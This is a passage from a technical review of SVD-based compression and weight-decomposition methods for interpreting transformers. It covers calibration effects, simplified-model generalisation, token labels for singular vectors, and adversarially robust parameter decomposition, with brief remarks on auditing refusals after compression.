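With the same original model and amount of compression, switching the calibration text more than quadrupled perplexity on Wikipedia. The method proposed in *FLRC* lowered all four of the compressed model's perplexity figures, but perplexity on each type of text was still lowest when the calibration data was of the same type. Sinha and Fleuret found a milder version of this effect. When they calibrated on WikiText-2 and kept 80% of LLaMA-7B's parameters, perplexity rose by 21% on WikiText-2 but by 64% on C4.

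*SVD-LLM V2* (2025) found that changing the number of calibration samples, or the random seed used to draw them, changed LLaMA-7B's perplexity by no more than 1%. It concludes that its method is not sensitive to the calibration set, but all the samples in that test came from the same source. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) switched the source from WikiText-2 to a broader collection of web text and found that this significantly affected every method tested. The switch raised the accuracy of a compressed Llama 3-8B from 49.9% to 51.2%.

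Mixed calibration data can reduce the performance lost to truncation. *Swift-SVD* (2026) compared three choices of calibration data across seven reasoning tests. Calibrating on examples from the same test worked best, a mixture from all seven was close behind, and general web text was clearly worse. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) found that calibrating in the language of a test worked better than calibrating in English. Its experiments include a method that rounds weights instead of lowering their rank.

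The amount of data needed also depends on the measure. In Sinha and Fleuret's experiments, perplexity barely improved beyond about 64 samples, but accuracy on reasoning tests kept rising steeply up to 128.

Anyone who uses such a truncation as an explanation is therefore describing what the model does on the calibration text.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a simplified transformer still matches the original when the inputs change. They trained small transformers to predict which closing bracket comes next in sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. Each model had two layers, one attention head per layer, and a 32-dimensional residual stream.

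A transformer can solve this task by counting. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In "( [ ]", for example, the depths are 1, 2, 1. The second-layer head then attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. Here that bracket is "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")". The trained models appeared to use a similar method.

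Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it might attend to, and the attention score is the inner product of the two. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, took their SVD, and projected both onto the k strongest directions. This limits the QK matrix to rank k, with directions chosen from the head's activity. They then compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

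With only four dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for familiar structures, where a structure is the pattern of opening and closing brackets, whatever their types. On new structures the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Grouping similar keys and queries into clusters and replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster had the same result.

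Judging from the errors, truncation seems to have removed some of the information that distinguishes individual depths. The strongest directions clearly separated odd depths from even ones, but separated individual depths less well. When the simplified head attended to the wrong bracket, that bracket was usually an even number of positions away from the right one. For example, in the sequence "( [ {", with depths 1, 2 and 3, a head that can only tell odd from even might attend to "(" instead of "{" and predict the wrong closing bracket. In familiar sequences, this coarse information was nearly always enough.

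Friedman and colleagues also tested sequences nested more than ten deep, on which the original model was about 75% accurate. At depths 11 and 12, it often succeeded where a version simplified to eight dimensions failed. At shallower depths, the two models tended to make the same kind of mistake, attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. The simplified model could therefore explain some of the original's errors at familiar depths, but not its behaviour at greater depths.

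They give two possible explanations. The SVD used only training sequences, so it may have dropped directions that the model needs for greater depths. In that case, adding unfamiliar sequences to the sample might help. Alternatively, an important feature may account for little of the variance, perhaps because it is rare or hard to compute, so the SVD could rank it low even if the sample included it. Hawes and Nolan's recurrent agents similarly needed components at new speeds that had seemed dispensable at familiar ones.

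A simplified model can also do better than the original. In another test, Friedman and colleagues replaced the second head's softmax with a rule that gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position, a change that doesn't depend on any sample of data. The new model matched the original closely on familiar and new structures, but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but still spread too much attention over others. An auditor who tested only the simplified version would overestimate the original's accuracy on deep nesting.

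In the second set of experiments, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one of the 16 attention heads at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same in cases the original model got right. Agreement was consistently lower in the unfamiliar languages than in Java. It was no lower for Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, perhaps because other features of the code also indicate which bracket comes next.

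One head stood out because reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on repeated words, such as a variable name used earlier in the function, to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Copying a name depends on attending to exactly the right place, which appears to need more dimensions in unfamiliar code. Agreement on spaces and common keywords fell much less, probably because the nearby text is enough to predict them. An average over all characters would have understated the damage to copying.

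These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger differences.

### Refusals, honesty and average loss

A small change in average loss can accompany a large change in rare behaviour. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. When GPT-J's perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0, its average loss per token rose by about 0.04. If the whole increase came from one token in a hundred, the model would be giving those tokens about a sixtieth of their former probability. Refusals make up a tiny share of ordinary text, so they could change this much with little effect on perplexity.

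Calibration data may make truncation more likely to change a model's refusals. Wikipedia articles contain few requests that a model ought to refuse, so a method that calibrates on them may give little weight to modes that matter mainly for refusals.

The most relevant measurements from these studies are about truthfulness. Sharma and colleagues tested truncated models on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with a misconception. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 56.2% for Llama 2 and from 54.9% to 55.6% for GPT-J, and stayed at 56.2% for RoBERTa. These results don't suggest that low rank makes a model less truthful, but they come from settings chosen to do well on this test. Llama 2's loss on the same questions got worse, rising from 0.95 to 1.04. TruthfulQA also isn't designed to detect when a model misleads a user despite having learned the right answer.

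Staats and colleagues warn that removing small singular values from an aligned model may damage its alignment. They infer this from BERT's loss of accuracy on yes-or-no questions and did not test an aligned model. The inference is plausible because developers usually teach models to refuse during fine-tuning, but refusals may not depend on the same modes as BERT's answers.

Khilar cites a related result for pruning, which deletes individual weights. In 2019 work by Hooker and colleagues, pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy but did disproportionately worse on under-represented groups. Shang and colleagues' compressed Mamba-2 models showed a similar mismatch between perplexity and recall.

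Sinha and Fleuret tested their compressed models on text prediction and seven reasoning benchmarks. Good scores on these don't show that a model still refuses the requests it refused before compression. To check that, an evaluator would need to give both models the same requests and compare their responses one by one, as Friedman and colleagues did with predictions. Comparing only overall refusal rates could miss a model that has started to refuse harmless requests and accept harmful ones. The requests should also include topics and languages missing from the calibration data, where compressed models tend to differ most from their originals.

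## Reading transformer weights through their singular vectors

Researchers also use the SVD to interpret a transformer's weights by trying to work out what each mode's input and output directions mean. They keep every mode, so any error comes from the interpretation.

### From a direction to a list of tokens

At the end of a language model, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to output it next. The modes of an OV matrix write into the residual stream, so the same matrix can turn their output directions into token scores:

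1. Take the SVD of the head's OV matrix.
2. Take the inner product of a mode's output direction with each token's vector in the unembedding matrix.
3. Sort the tokens by score and label the mode by those at the top.

In GPT-2 Small, for example, *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) reports that the top tokens for the strongest mode of head 9 in layer 10 are "her", "she", "She", "herself" and "hers". The tokens at the bottom of the list also matter, because the mode raises them and lowers the top tokens when the input points against the mode's input direction.

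Researchers interpret input directions the same way, but compare them with the embedding vectors that encode tokens at the start of the model. A QK mode has two input directions, one for the token that attends and one for the token it attends to. In an MLP layer, only the input side of the first matrix and the output side of the second lie in the residual stream. The other sides are lists of neurons, which have no direct translation into tokens.

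Millidge and Black described this use of the SVD in 2022. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) reports their finding that the output directions of OV matrices tend to have recognisable meanings, and that in some heads most of the directions share a single topic. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) applies the SVD to MLP matrices and presents it as an alternative to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activity into features. The SVD needs no training and introduces no approximation error, but the labels given to its directions can still be wrong.

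The nearest token or concept may capture only part of a direction's meaning. If a direction means "a red apple" and the available labels include only "red" and "apple", the nearest match loses half of the meaning. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026), which studies CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, therefore describes each direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts. One direction is 0.31 "pink red", 0.16 "red telephone" and smaller amounts of other reds. The method also favours concepts that resemble those already chosen, which makes the descriptions easier to read but could make a direction with a mixed meaning look more coherent than it is.

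A more serious problem is that later layers can change what a direction does. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested this in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model. They added output directions to the residual stream and compared the resulting changes in the logits with the changes that vocabulary projection predicted. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two put the tokens in the same order, and 0 means no relation:

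| Layers | MLP directions | Attention directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Token labels were therefore a good guide to the effects of directions in the last layer, but almost useless for MLP directions in the first six layers. An early direction may still have a clear meaning that only later layers use.

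### Which modes a task uses

A token label also doesn't tell us whether a mode matters for a given task. Ahmad and colleagues gave every mode in GPT-2 Small an adjustable mask between 0 and 1. For the OV and MLP matrices, a mode with mask m receives m times its normal input plus (1 − m) times its input from a corrupted prompt, which is a slightly altered version with a different right answer. For the QK matrices, the mask simply scales the mode. Training adjusted only the masks, to minimise

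KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ × (sum of the masks)

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original model's, and the second pushes the masks towards zero. Ahmad and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the second, it completes a year that must be later than one in the prompt. In the third, it chooses "he" or "she" to match a name.

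| Task | Modes masked out | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match with full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 97% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The low match on years may be partly harmless, since many years are valid answers, but the masked model clearly doesn't reproduce the original model's prediction. Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned masks preserved predictions much better than masks that kept the strongest modes or random ones, but their tables give no figures for this comparison.

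Their measurements of individual modes show why strength is a poor guide. The amount written below is the singular value times the average input along the mode:

| Mode | Top tokens | Singular value | Amount written, "he" prompts | Amount written, "she" prompts | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 7, second mode | His, his, He | 8.9 | 1.0 | −4.0 | 1.00 |
| Layer 10, head 9, first mode | her, she, She | 9.2 | −2.5 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
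| Layer 11, head 7, first mode | herself, Her, her | 22.1 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 0.00001 |

The third mode is the strongest and has an obvious feminine label, but it writes almost the same amount whichever pronoun is correct. Its mask is near zero because feeding it the corrupted prompt changes almost nothing, even though the mode pushes towards feminine tokens on every prompt. The masks pick out what distinguishes a prompt from its corrupted version, so someone using them to look for a constant bias towards some output could miss it.

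To test whether the gender modes control the pronoun, Ahmad and colleagues replaced each mode's input with its average for the opposite gender. At normal strength, this changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the change raised these rates to 100% and 67%, and at five times the strength both were 100%. The amplified changes show that these directions can determine the pronoun, but the unamplified change is better evidence of how much the model normally relies on them. Its small effect on "she" predictions suggests that something else helps produce "she".

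Modes can also split a head's work into parts. Earlier research had described head 6 in layer 9 as a "name mover", which attends to names and copies them. Among its 64 QK modes, the first (mask 0.53) responds to the start of the text, the seventh (0.64) separates names from verbs, and the 28th (0.97) responds to names, especially at their first mention. But a mode with an interpretable role could still get a low mask. In the task about years, one mode of another head gave its highest score to the relevant year in 91% of prompts, yet its mask was near zero, perhaps because other modes did the same job.

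### When a singular vector matches a feature

There are three general reasons to expect that modes won't match a model's features. Two of them come from superposition: singular vectors must be perpendicular, which features in superposition can't all be, and a matrix may have far fewer modes than the model has features. One set of features that a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-2 Small has 24,576 members in a 768-dimensional residual stream, and a single head has only 64 modes to read them with. (A trained decomposition can avoid this limit by using more rank-one parts than the matrix has rank.)

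The singular vectors can also be unstable when two singular values are nearly equal. The matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 4.99) has singular vectors along the two axes. Changing both zeros to 0.005 barely affects any output, but turns the singular vectors by 22.5 degrees. The token labels could therefore change completely even though the network computed almost the same thing.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ask when the match should nevertheless be good. Suppose a head should attend from one token to another only if the first contains feature x₁ and the second contains feature y₁. They prove that the trained QK matrix then has a single mode, with input directions proportional to

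Σ_X⁻¹ x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹ y₁

where Σ_X = x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … sums over every feature that can occur in the first token, and Σ_Y does the same for the second. The proof assumes that the target attention comes from a matrix of this form and shows that training recovers it. The assumption is reasonable, because this matrix is the best least-squares fit to a score of 1 for the chosen pair of features and 0 for all others.

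For example, let x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away. Then Σ_X⁻¹x₁ is proportional to (1, −0.58). This direction is perpendicular to x₂, so the head does not respond to x₂, but it is also 30 degrees from x₁. The singular vector detects the feature well but does not point in the feature's direction, so a token label based on it could mislead. Multiplying by Σ_X recovers x₁ exactly, but this requires knowing all the features first.

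When the features spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vectors match x₁ and y₁ exactly. A second theorem covers nearly even features. It measures unevenness by the spectral norm of E_X, where Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E_X) for N features in D dimensions, and requires this norm to be below 0.5. If both sets of features are equally uneven, the bound on the angle is uninformative unless the norm is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues measured norms from 10 to 55 across the layers of GPT-2, using sparse autoencoder features as a stand-in for the true ones, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that model.

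They argue that the theorem is too pessimistic. In a toy model with 20 features in ten dimensions, they stretched the features along one direction until the unevenness matched GPT-2's, and the average cosine similarity between features and their best-matching singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This is less impressive than it sounds, because even a random direction has a best match of about 0.6 among ten singular vectors in ten dimensions.

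The same toy model partly addresses the objection about angles. When training could adjust the features as well as the head, the features that the head used became nearly perpendicular to each other and to the other features. This happened because the toy model also had to reconstruct its inputs, and overlapping features made that harder. When the model had 100 features in 50 dimensions and the head used 20 pairs of features, every pair matched a mode.

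When the head had fewer dimensions than pairs to detect, the least important pairs shared the weakest mode, and the head could no longer tell them apart. The other modes still mostly matched one pair each. Sharing would be a problem for an auditor, because a rare but dangerous feature could be among those sharing a mode. Franco and colleagues gave each pair a different importance, which helps keep the singular values distinct, but real features may not differ so clearly in importance.

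### Testing for a match in real models

In a real language model, nobody knows the true features, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the match. The attention score between tokens with vectors r and s splits into one term per mode:

rᵀWs = σ₁(rᵀu₁)(v₁ᵀs) + σ₂(rᵀu₂)(v₂ᵀs) + …

Here W is the QK matrix, and u_k and v_k are the two input directions of mode k. If modes match features and a head attends because of a few features, only a few terms should be large. They first subtracted the average score of the other tokens, because the softmax depends on differences between scores.

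They ran this test on heads in Pythia-160M and GPT-2 that earlier work had linked to the task of completing a sentence with the right name. In Pythia, one to four modes were typically enough to reach the score. This count somewhat understates the number of modes involved, because it uses the smallest set of terms that reaches the total and ignores negative terms that cancel the excess. A separate measure of concentration showed the same trend, with scores concentrating in fewer terms during training.

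As a control, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the concentration disappeared. A few large singular values therefore can't explain the concentration, and some of the largest terms came from modes with the smallest singular values. Some heads showed much weaker concentration than others. The control supports the view that these heads use particular modes, but it doesn't identify the features or show that each feature corresponds to a single mode.

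### Communication between heads

Modes can also show how one head affects another. If an early head writes along a direction w and a later head's QK mode reads a direction u, the overlap uᵀw determines how strongly the early head can influence where the later one attends. Hawes and Nolan used the same calculation to find which modes of a recurrent network drive one another. A large overlap stands out because two random directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream have an overlap of only about 0.04.

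According to Franco and colleagues, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that heads in different layers communicate through low-rank subspaces defined by their singular vectors. Franco and Crovella then used singular vectors to trace circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together. When a few modes account for a head's attention score, researchers need to search only a few directions for signals from earlier layers. In their 2025 work, Franco and Crovella found that features identified this way affected the model's performance, and that some singular vectors were nearly identical in several heads.

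This is stronger evidence than a token label because it connects what one component writes to what another reads. But it can miss indirect communication. An MLP layer between two heads may turn one direction into another, so the heads may communicate even if their directions barely overlap.

### Modes of column blocks

Manvi and Tajreen also tested a different way to split a matrix into modes. They cut the columns of each matrix into blocks, usually 512 wide, and took the SVD of each block. In an MLP output matrix, each column belongs to one neuron, so a mode of a block reads only the neurons in that block. They then measured the average share of a layer's squared output that lay along each output direction, minus the share along a random direction, and compared the block modes with the same number of modes from the whole matrix:

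| Matrix | Block modes | Whole-matrix modes | Highest possible average for perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output, layer 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| MLP output, layer 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Attention output, layer 12 | 0.202 | 0.090 | 0.125 |
| Attention output, layer 18 | 0.383 | 0.102 | 0.125 |

Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single SVD summarises the matrix poorly, but the last column, calculated here for their default settings, suggests a flaw in the comparison. The attention matrices have four blocks with two modes each, so the comparison uses eight directions. The eight whole-matrix modes are perpendicular, so their shares of the output can't average more than one eighth. Modes from different blocks don't have to be perpendicular, so several can point nearly the same way, and the same part of the output is then counted repeatedly. In layer 18, the block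 modes' shares add up to about three times the whole output, which is possible only with heavy overlap. The whole-matrix modes' shares add up to about 82%, so together they capture most of the output.

The block modes passed all of Manvi and Tajreen's checks for all 182 matrices, but this is weak evidence because the program searched over block sizes and other settings and kept the best passing trial. The vocabulary projection check also required a correlation of only 0.05, or a similarly small overlap between the top tokens, and didn't apply to the first six layers. Manvi and Tajreen don't give the modes human-readable meanings, so the study doesn't show which kind of mode is easier to interpret.

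### The same matrix in different models

Even a correct description of one matrix may reveal very little about the whole model. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that two transformers can compute different functions and still have an identical weight matrix at any chosen position. The argument starts with a large transformer with random weights and only ever prunes it, leaving the remaining weights unchanged:

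1. Choose any two target transformers with L layers each, and a random transformer with 4L layers that are sufficiently wide.
2. Prune two random layers to imitate one target layer. This works because a wide random layer offers many paths from each input to each output, and pruning selects which paths remain. Twenty random numbers have over a million possible subsets, so the sum of some subset is probably very close to any moderate target weight.
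3. Repeat this for each target layer, which uses 2L of the random layers.
4. Prune the other 2L layers so that they pass their input through almost unchanged. These layers can be anywhere in the network.
5. Choose any weight matrix in the random transformer, and arrange the construction so that it falls in a pass-through layer. Prune it in the same way for both targets.

The two resulting networks imitate different targets but share the chosen matrix, so no method that uses only that matrix can tell them apart. Given enough width, this holds with probability as close to 1 as desired. The construction would also let the two networks share all of their pass-through layers, so examining several matrices isn't necessarily enough to distinguish them.

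The theorem proves that such networks exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. The shared matrix also does almost nothing in either network, and a trained model may have few matrices like that. A researcher could still correctly describe what the matrix does to its input, but would be wrong to infer from that what the whole model does.

Wen and colleagues also give an example that can arise through training. They studied sequences of nested brackets, as Friedman and colleagues did, and proved that a two-layer transformer can predict them with attention spread evenly over all earlier positions. The contributions of matched brackets cancel out, and the MLP predicts the next bracket from what remains. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention weights to zero and trained the rest, the models were more than 99% accurate. Their QK matrices had no modes, so these matrices don't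 show how the model tracks brackets. With ordinary training, models trained from different random seeds were at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns differed almost as much as random ones.

The theorem doesn't apply to methods that connect a matrix to the rest of the network. Wen and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict work on circuits, which follows a computation through several components. The theorem also doesn't apply to ablations, or to Ahmad and colleagues' masks, which are trained according to their effect on the whole model's output. However, these methods depend on the prompts a researcher chooses, which reading the weights directly was supposed to avoid. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues cover the whole network and every input, but only for very small models.

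## Rank-one components trained to be faithful

Like the SVD, parameter decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one terms, but it finds the terms by training, based on how removing them affects the model's output. The terms don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix.

### More components than the rank

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use a toy model of superposition to show why the extra terms can be necessary. The model takes five numbers, most of them zero, compresses them into two and then reconstructs the original five:

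x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and five columns, and after training the columns often form a regular pentagon. If only the third input is non-zero, the product Wx uses only the third column. The natural parts of W are therefore five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Each has rank one, and they sum to W. W has rank two, so the SVD gives at most two modes and can't find all five parts.

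Braun and colleagues recovered the five columns using attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each of its components has a value for every weight in the network. Training pushes the components to sum to the original weights, and a penalty on their singular values keeps their rank low. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, and trains the top few to reproduce the output on their own. In the toy model, the components pointed almost exactly along the columns of W (average cosine similarity 0.998), but were about 11% too short. The method also separated 100 simple functions in a network with only 50 neurons, though some components partly handled a second function.

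Components as large as the whole network would take far too much memory for a language model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore limits each component to a rank-one part of a single matrix. It also replaces the gradient estimates with a trained function that predicts which components matter on each input, and tests the predictions by weakening the other components by random amounts. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all of Braun and colleagues' toy models. However, it splits any mechanism that spans several ranks or layers into pieces that researchers must then group.

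### Decomposing a whole language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices together. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as W = u₁v₁ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ. Component c reads v_c and writes u_c. The remainder Δ is whatever the components leave out, so the parts always sum exactly to W.
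2. Train a second transformer to read the model's internal activity and give each component a score g_c between 0 and 1 at every token position. A score of 1 means that the model needs the component there. A score of 0 means that removing any fraction of it should make no difference. Δ always has a score of 0.
3. Multiply each component by a mask m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, where r_c lies between 0 and 1. If g_c = 1, the component keeps its full strength whatever r_c is. If g_c = 0, it can have any strength from zero to full.
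4. Run the masked model with random values of r_c, and again with values found by gradient ascent, which searches for the masks that change the model's predictions most.
5. Adjust the components and the scores to reduce the KL divergence from the original predictions in both runs. Penalties keep the scores low and Δ small, and discourage components that the model needs very often.

Training penalizes frequent use because one rank-one component can do two unrelated jobs, such as one when the input points along v_c and another when it points the opposite way. The penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency of use, so one component used on half of all tokens adds more to the penalty than two components used on a quarter each add together.

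### Why every combination of ablations matters

Suppose that a weight of 3 is the sum of three parts: 3, 5 and −5. Removing the 5 and the −5 together leaves the weight unchanged because they cancel, but removing only the 5 changes it to −2. A test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would not show that both affect the output, so Bushnaq and colleagues count components as unneeded only if the output stays the same under every combination of removals, including partial removals.

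Without this rule, a decomposition could match the model perfectly yet not reflect how it works. For example, a network with a single weight of 2 and three training inputs could be split into three components of 2, one for each input, plus a Δ of −4. The parts sum to 2, and each component alone gives the right output on its input. This would wrongly suggest that the network has three specialised parts. Restoring a second component doubles the output, so this decomposition breaks the rule. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same problem for a whole network, where a decomposition with one component per training example would amount to a lookup table.

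The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the model's answer to one prompt and a second set accounts for its answer to another, keeping both sets should preserve both answers. Without the rule, explanations of many single prompts might not combine into an explanation of the model.

Nobody can test every combination of components, since 10,000 components have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations even if each can only be on or off. Random masks sample typical combinations, and gradient ascent is used to search for harmful ones. Gradient ascent can miss the worst case, unlike the worst-case ablations in compact proofs.

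### What the components reproduce

The decomposition had room for 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were live at the end of training. The model needed 205 of them at an average token position. There were fewer live components than the 18,432 SVD modes the 24 matrices could have in total, although the method allows more. Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated the training with room for between half and four times as many components. By a stricter count, 6,500 to 7,000 were live each time, which suggests that the number depends more on the model than on the room available.

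Many components have a recognisable role. One query component in the second layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when a word like "it" or "there" comes before the verb. The attention components tend to span several heads. Removing one query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query component had no distinguishable effect. An SVD of a single head's QK matrix would show only that head's part in this behaviour.

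Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text with different masks. The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute at which it had reached the same loss:

| What the model keeps | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| All its weights (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed components and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
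| Components with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Components with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The components together account for nearly all of the model's performance, so very little of it depends on Δ. Keeping only the components with a score above 0 raises perplexity by about 26%, to a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. Restoring random amounts of the other components lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, so they do make a difference. The 205 components kept per position therefore reproduce a noticeably weaker model, and some of what the original learned is in components that the method scored as unneeded.

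### How much robustness is enough

Adversarial masks change the predictions much more, and the damage grows with the length of the search:

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the masked model typically gives the tokens the original model would choose a little under half their original probability. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search had therefore made the model far worse than uniform guessing by weakening only parts that were supposed to be unneeded.

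Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may not be desirable. In a model with superposition, every unused component may add a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 of them each add 0.01 or −0.01, in equal numbers. The noise cancels when all of them are present and typically comes to about 0.3 with random masks, but an adversary can raise it to 50 by keeping the positive half and removing the rest. These components do affect the output, but a description that leaves them out would be much shorter and almost always right. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform.

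This is a sensible standard for editing a model, since nobody would choose an edit by searching for the most harmful combination. But it doesn't fully explain the table. Bushnaq and colleagues made the search use the same masks for a batch of 128 texts so that it couldn't exploit the noise in a single text, and the search still broke the model. They acknowledge that the decomposition isn't robust to 160 steps and suspect it could be made much more robust. They leave open how much robustness researchers need to combine explanations of separate prompts.

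A harmful mask is evidence against the claim that the masked components are irrelevant. A safety argument based on examining only the 205 needed components would depend on that claim. The mask isn't evidence that the deployed model will misbehave, because that model runs with all of its weights.

### Six components that seem to explain a pronoun

One case study by Bushnaq and colleagues shows how misleading the weaker test can be. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that would still predict "her" with all the others completely removed, and were left with only six, in two groups. One group carried information about the princess's gender to the next position, and the other recognised "lost" as a verb that a pronoun might follow.

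With only these six components, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. They also gave the right pronoun when "lady" replaced "princess". But when Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversary choose how much of the other components to restore, four steps of gradient ascent brought the probability of "her" below 0.0005. The six components are enough to produce "her" on their own, but they leave out whatever stops the rest of the network from producing something else.

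Searching with adversarial masks gave a set of 150 components instead. With only these components, the model gave "her" a probability of 1.000, but this fell to 0.443 under adversarial masks, so even this set is incomplete. Nobody has yet worked out what all 150 do.

Ablation inside a simplified model can mislead as well. In another case study, where the model had to close an angle bracket, removing a group of attention components from the original model cut the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same group from the simplified version, with all the unneeded components also removed, the probability stayed at about 1.000, so someone who experimented only on that version would conclude that these components don't matter.

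Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects any method that looks for a small sufficient set and tests it only by removing everything else. Much of the existing work on circuits uses such methods.

### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a separate network, wider than the MLP layer it imitates, that activates only a few of its units on each token. Researchers interpret these units instead of the original neurons. A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer, while the units of a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers.

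Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the increase in loss. For a given number of active parts, their decomposition increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder did. This held whether they counted active parts per matrix, per MLP layer or by the number of weights involved. But the comparison favoured their method because they had trained it to match the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to match the activity at each layer.

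When they trained the transcoders on the final predictions too, this lead disappeared. The results then depended on what input each replacement layer received. It could receive either the original model's activity or activity that already contained errors from earlier replacements. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and for the decomposition:

| Method | Tested on original activity | Tested on activity with earlier errors |
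|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activity | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activity with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders did better than the decomposition in the setting they were trained for, but failed badly in the other. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained on activity with errors had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes as well as to imitate the MLP layers. A faithful copy of each layer would score about the same in both tests. The decomposition comes closer to doing so, probably because its parts are pieces of the original weights and were trained under many kinds of ablation.

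However, transcoders trained layer by layer in the usual way were more reproducible than the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method from several random seeds and matched the most similar parts across runs. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders, while for the decomposition it was 0.48 for the directions that components write and 0.52 for those they read. The SVD gives the same modes every time, as long as the singular values are distinct. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, two auditors could reasonably describe the same weights in terms of different parts, and finding no dangerous component in one decomposition wouldn't rule out finding one in another.

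### Components tied to features

Larger models are harder to decompose this way. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the final output is too distant a training signal for a matrix deep inside a large model. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, trains each matrix's components to reproduce that matrix's output. It also pairs each component with a feature of the model's activity. A sparse autoencoder learns the features alongside the components, and a component is on only when its feature is present.

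Cao and colleagues compared methods on one matrix from each of three models. For each component, a language model saw four text excerpts that activated it and one that had activated a different component, and had to pick out the odd one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time:

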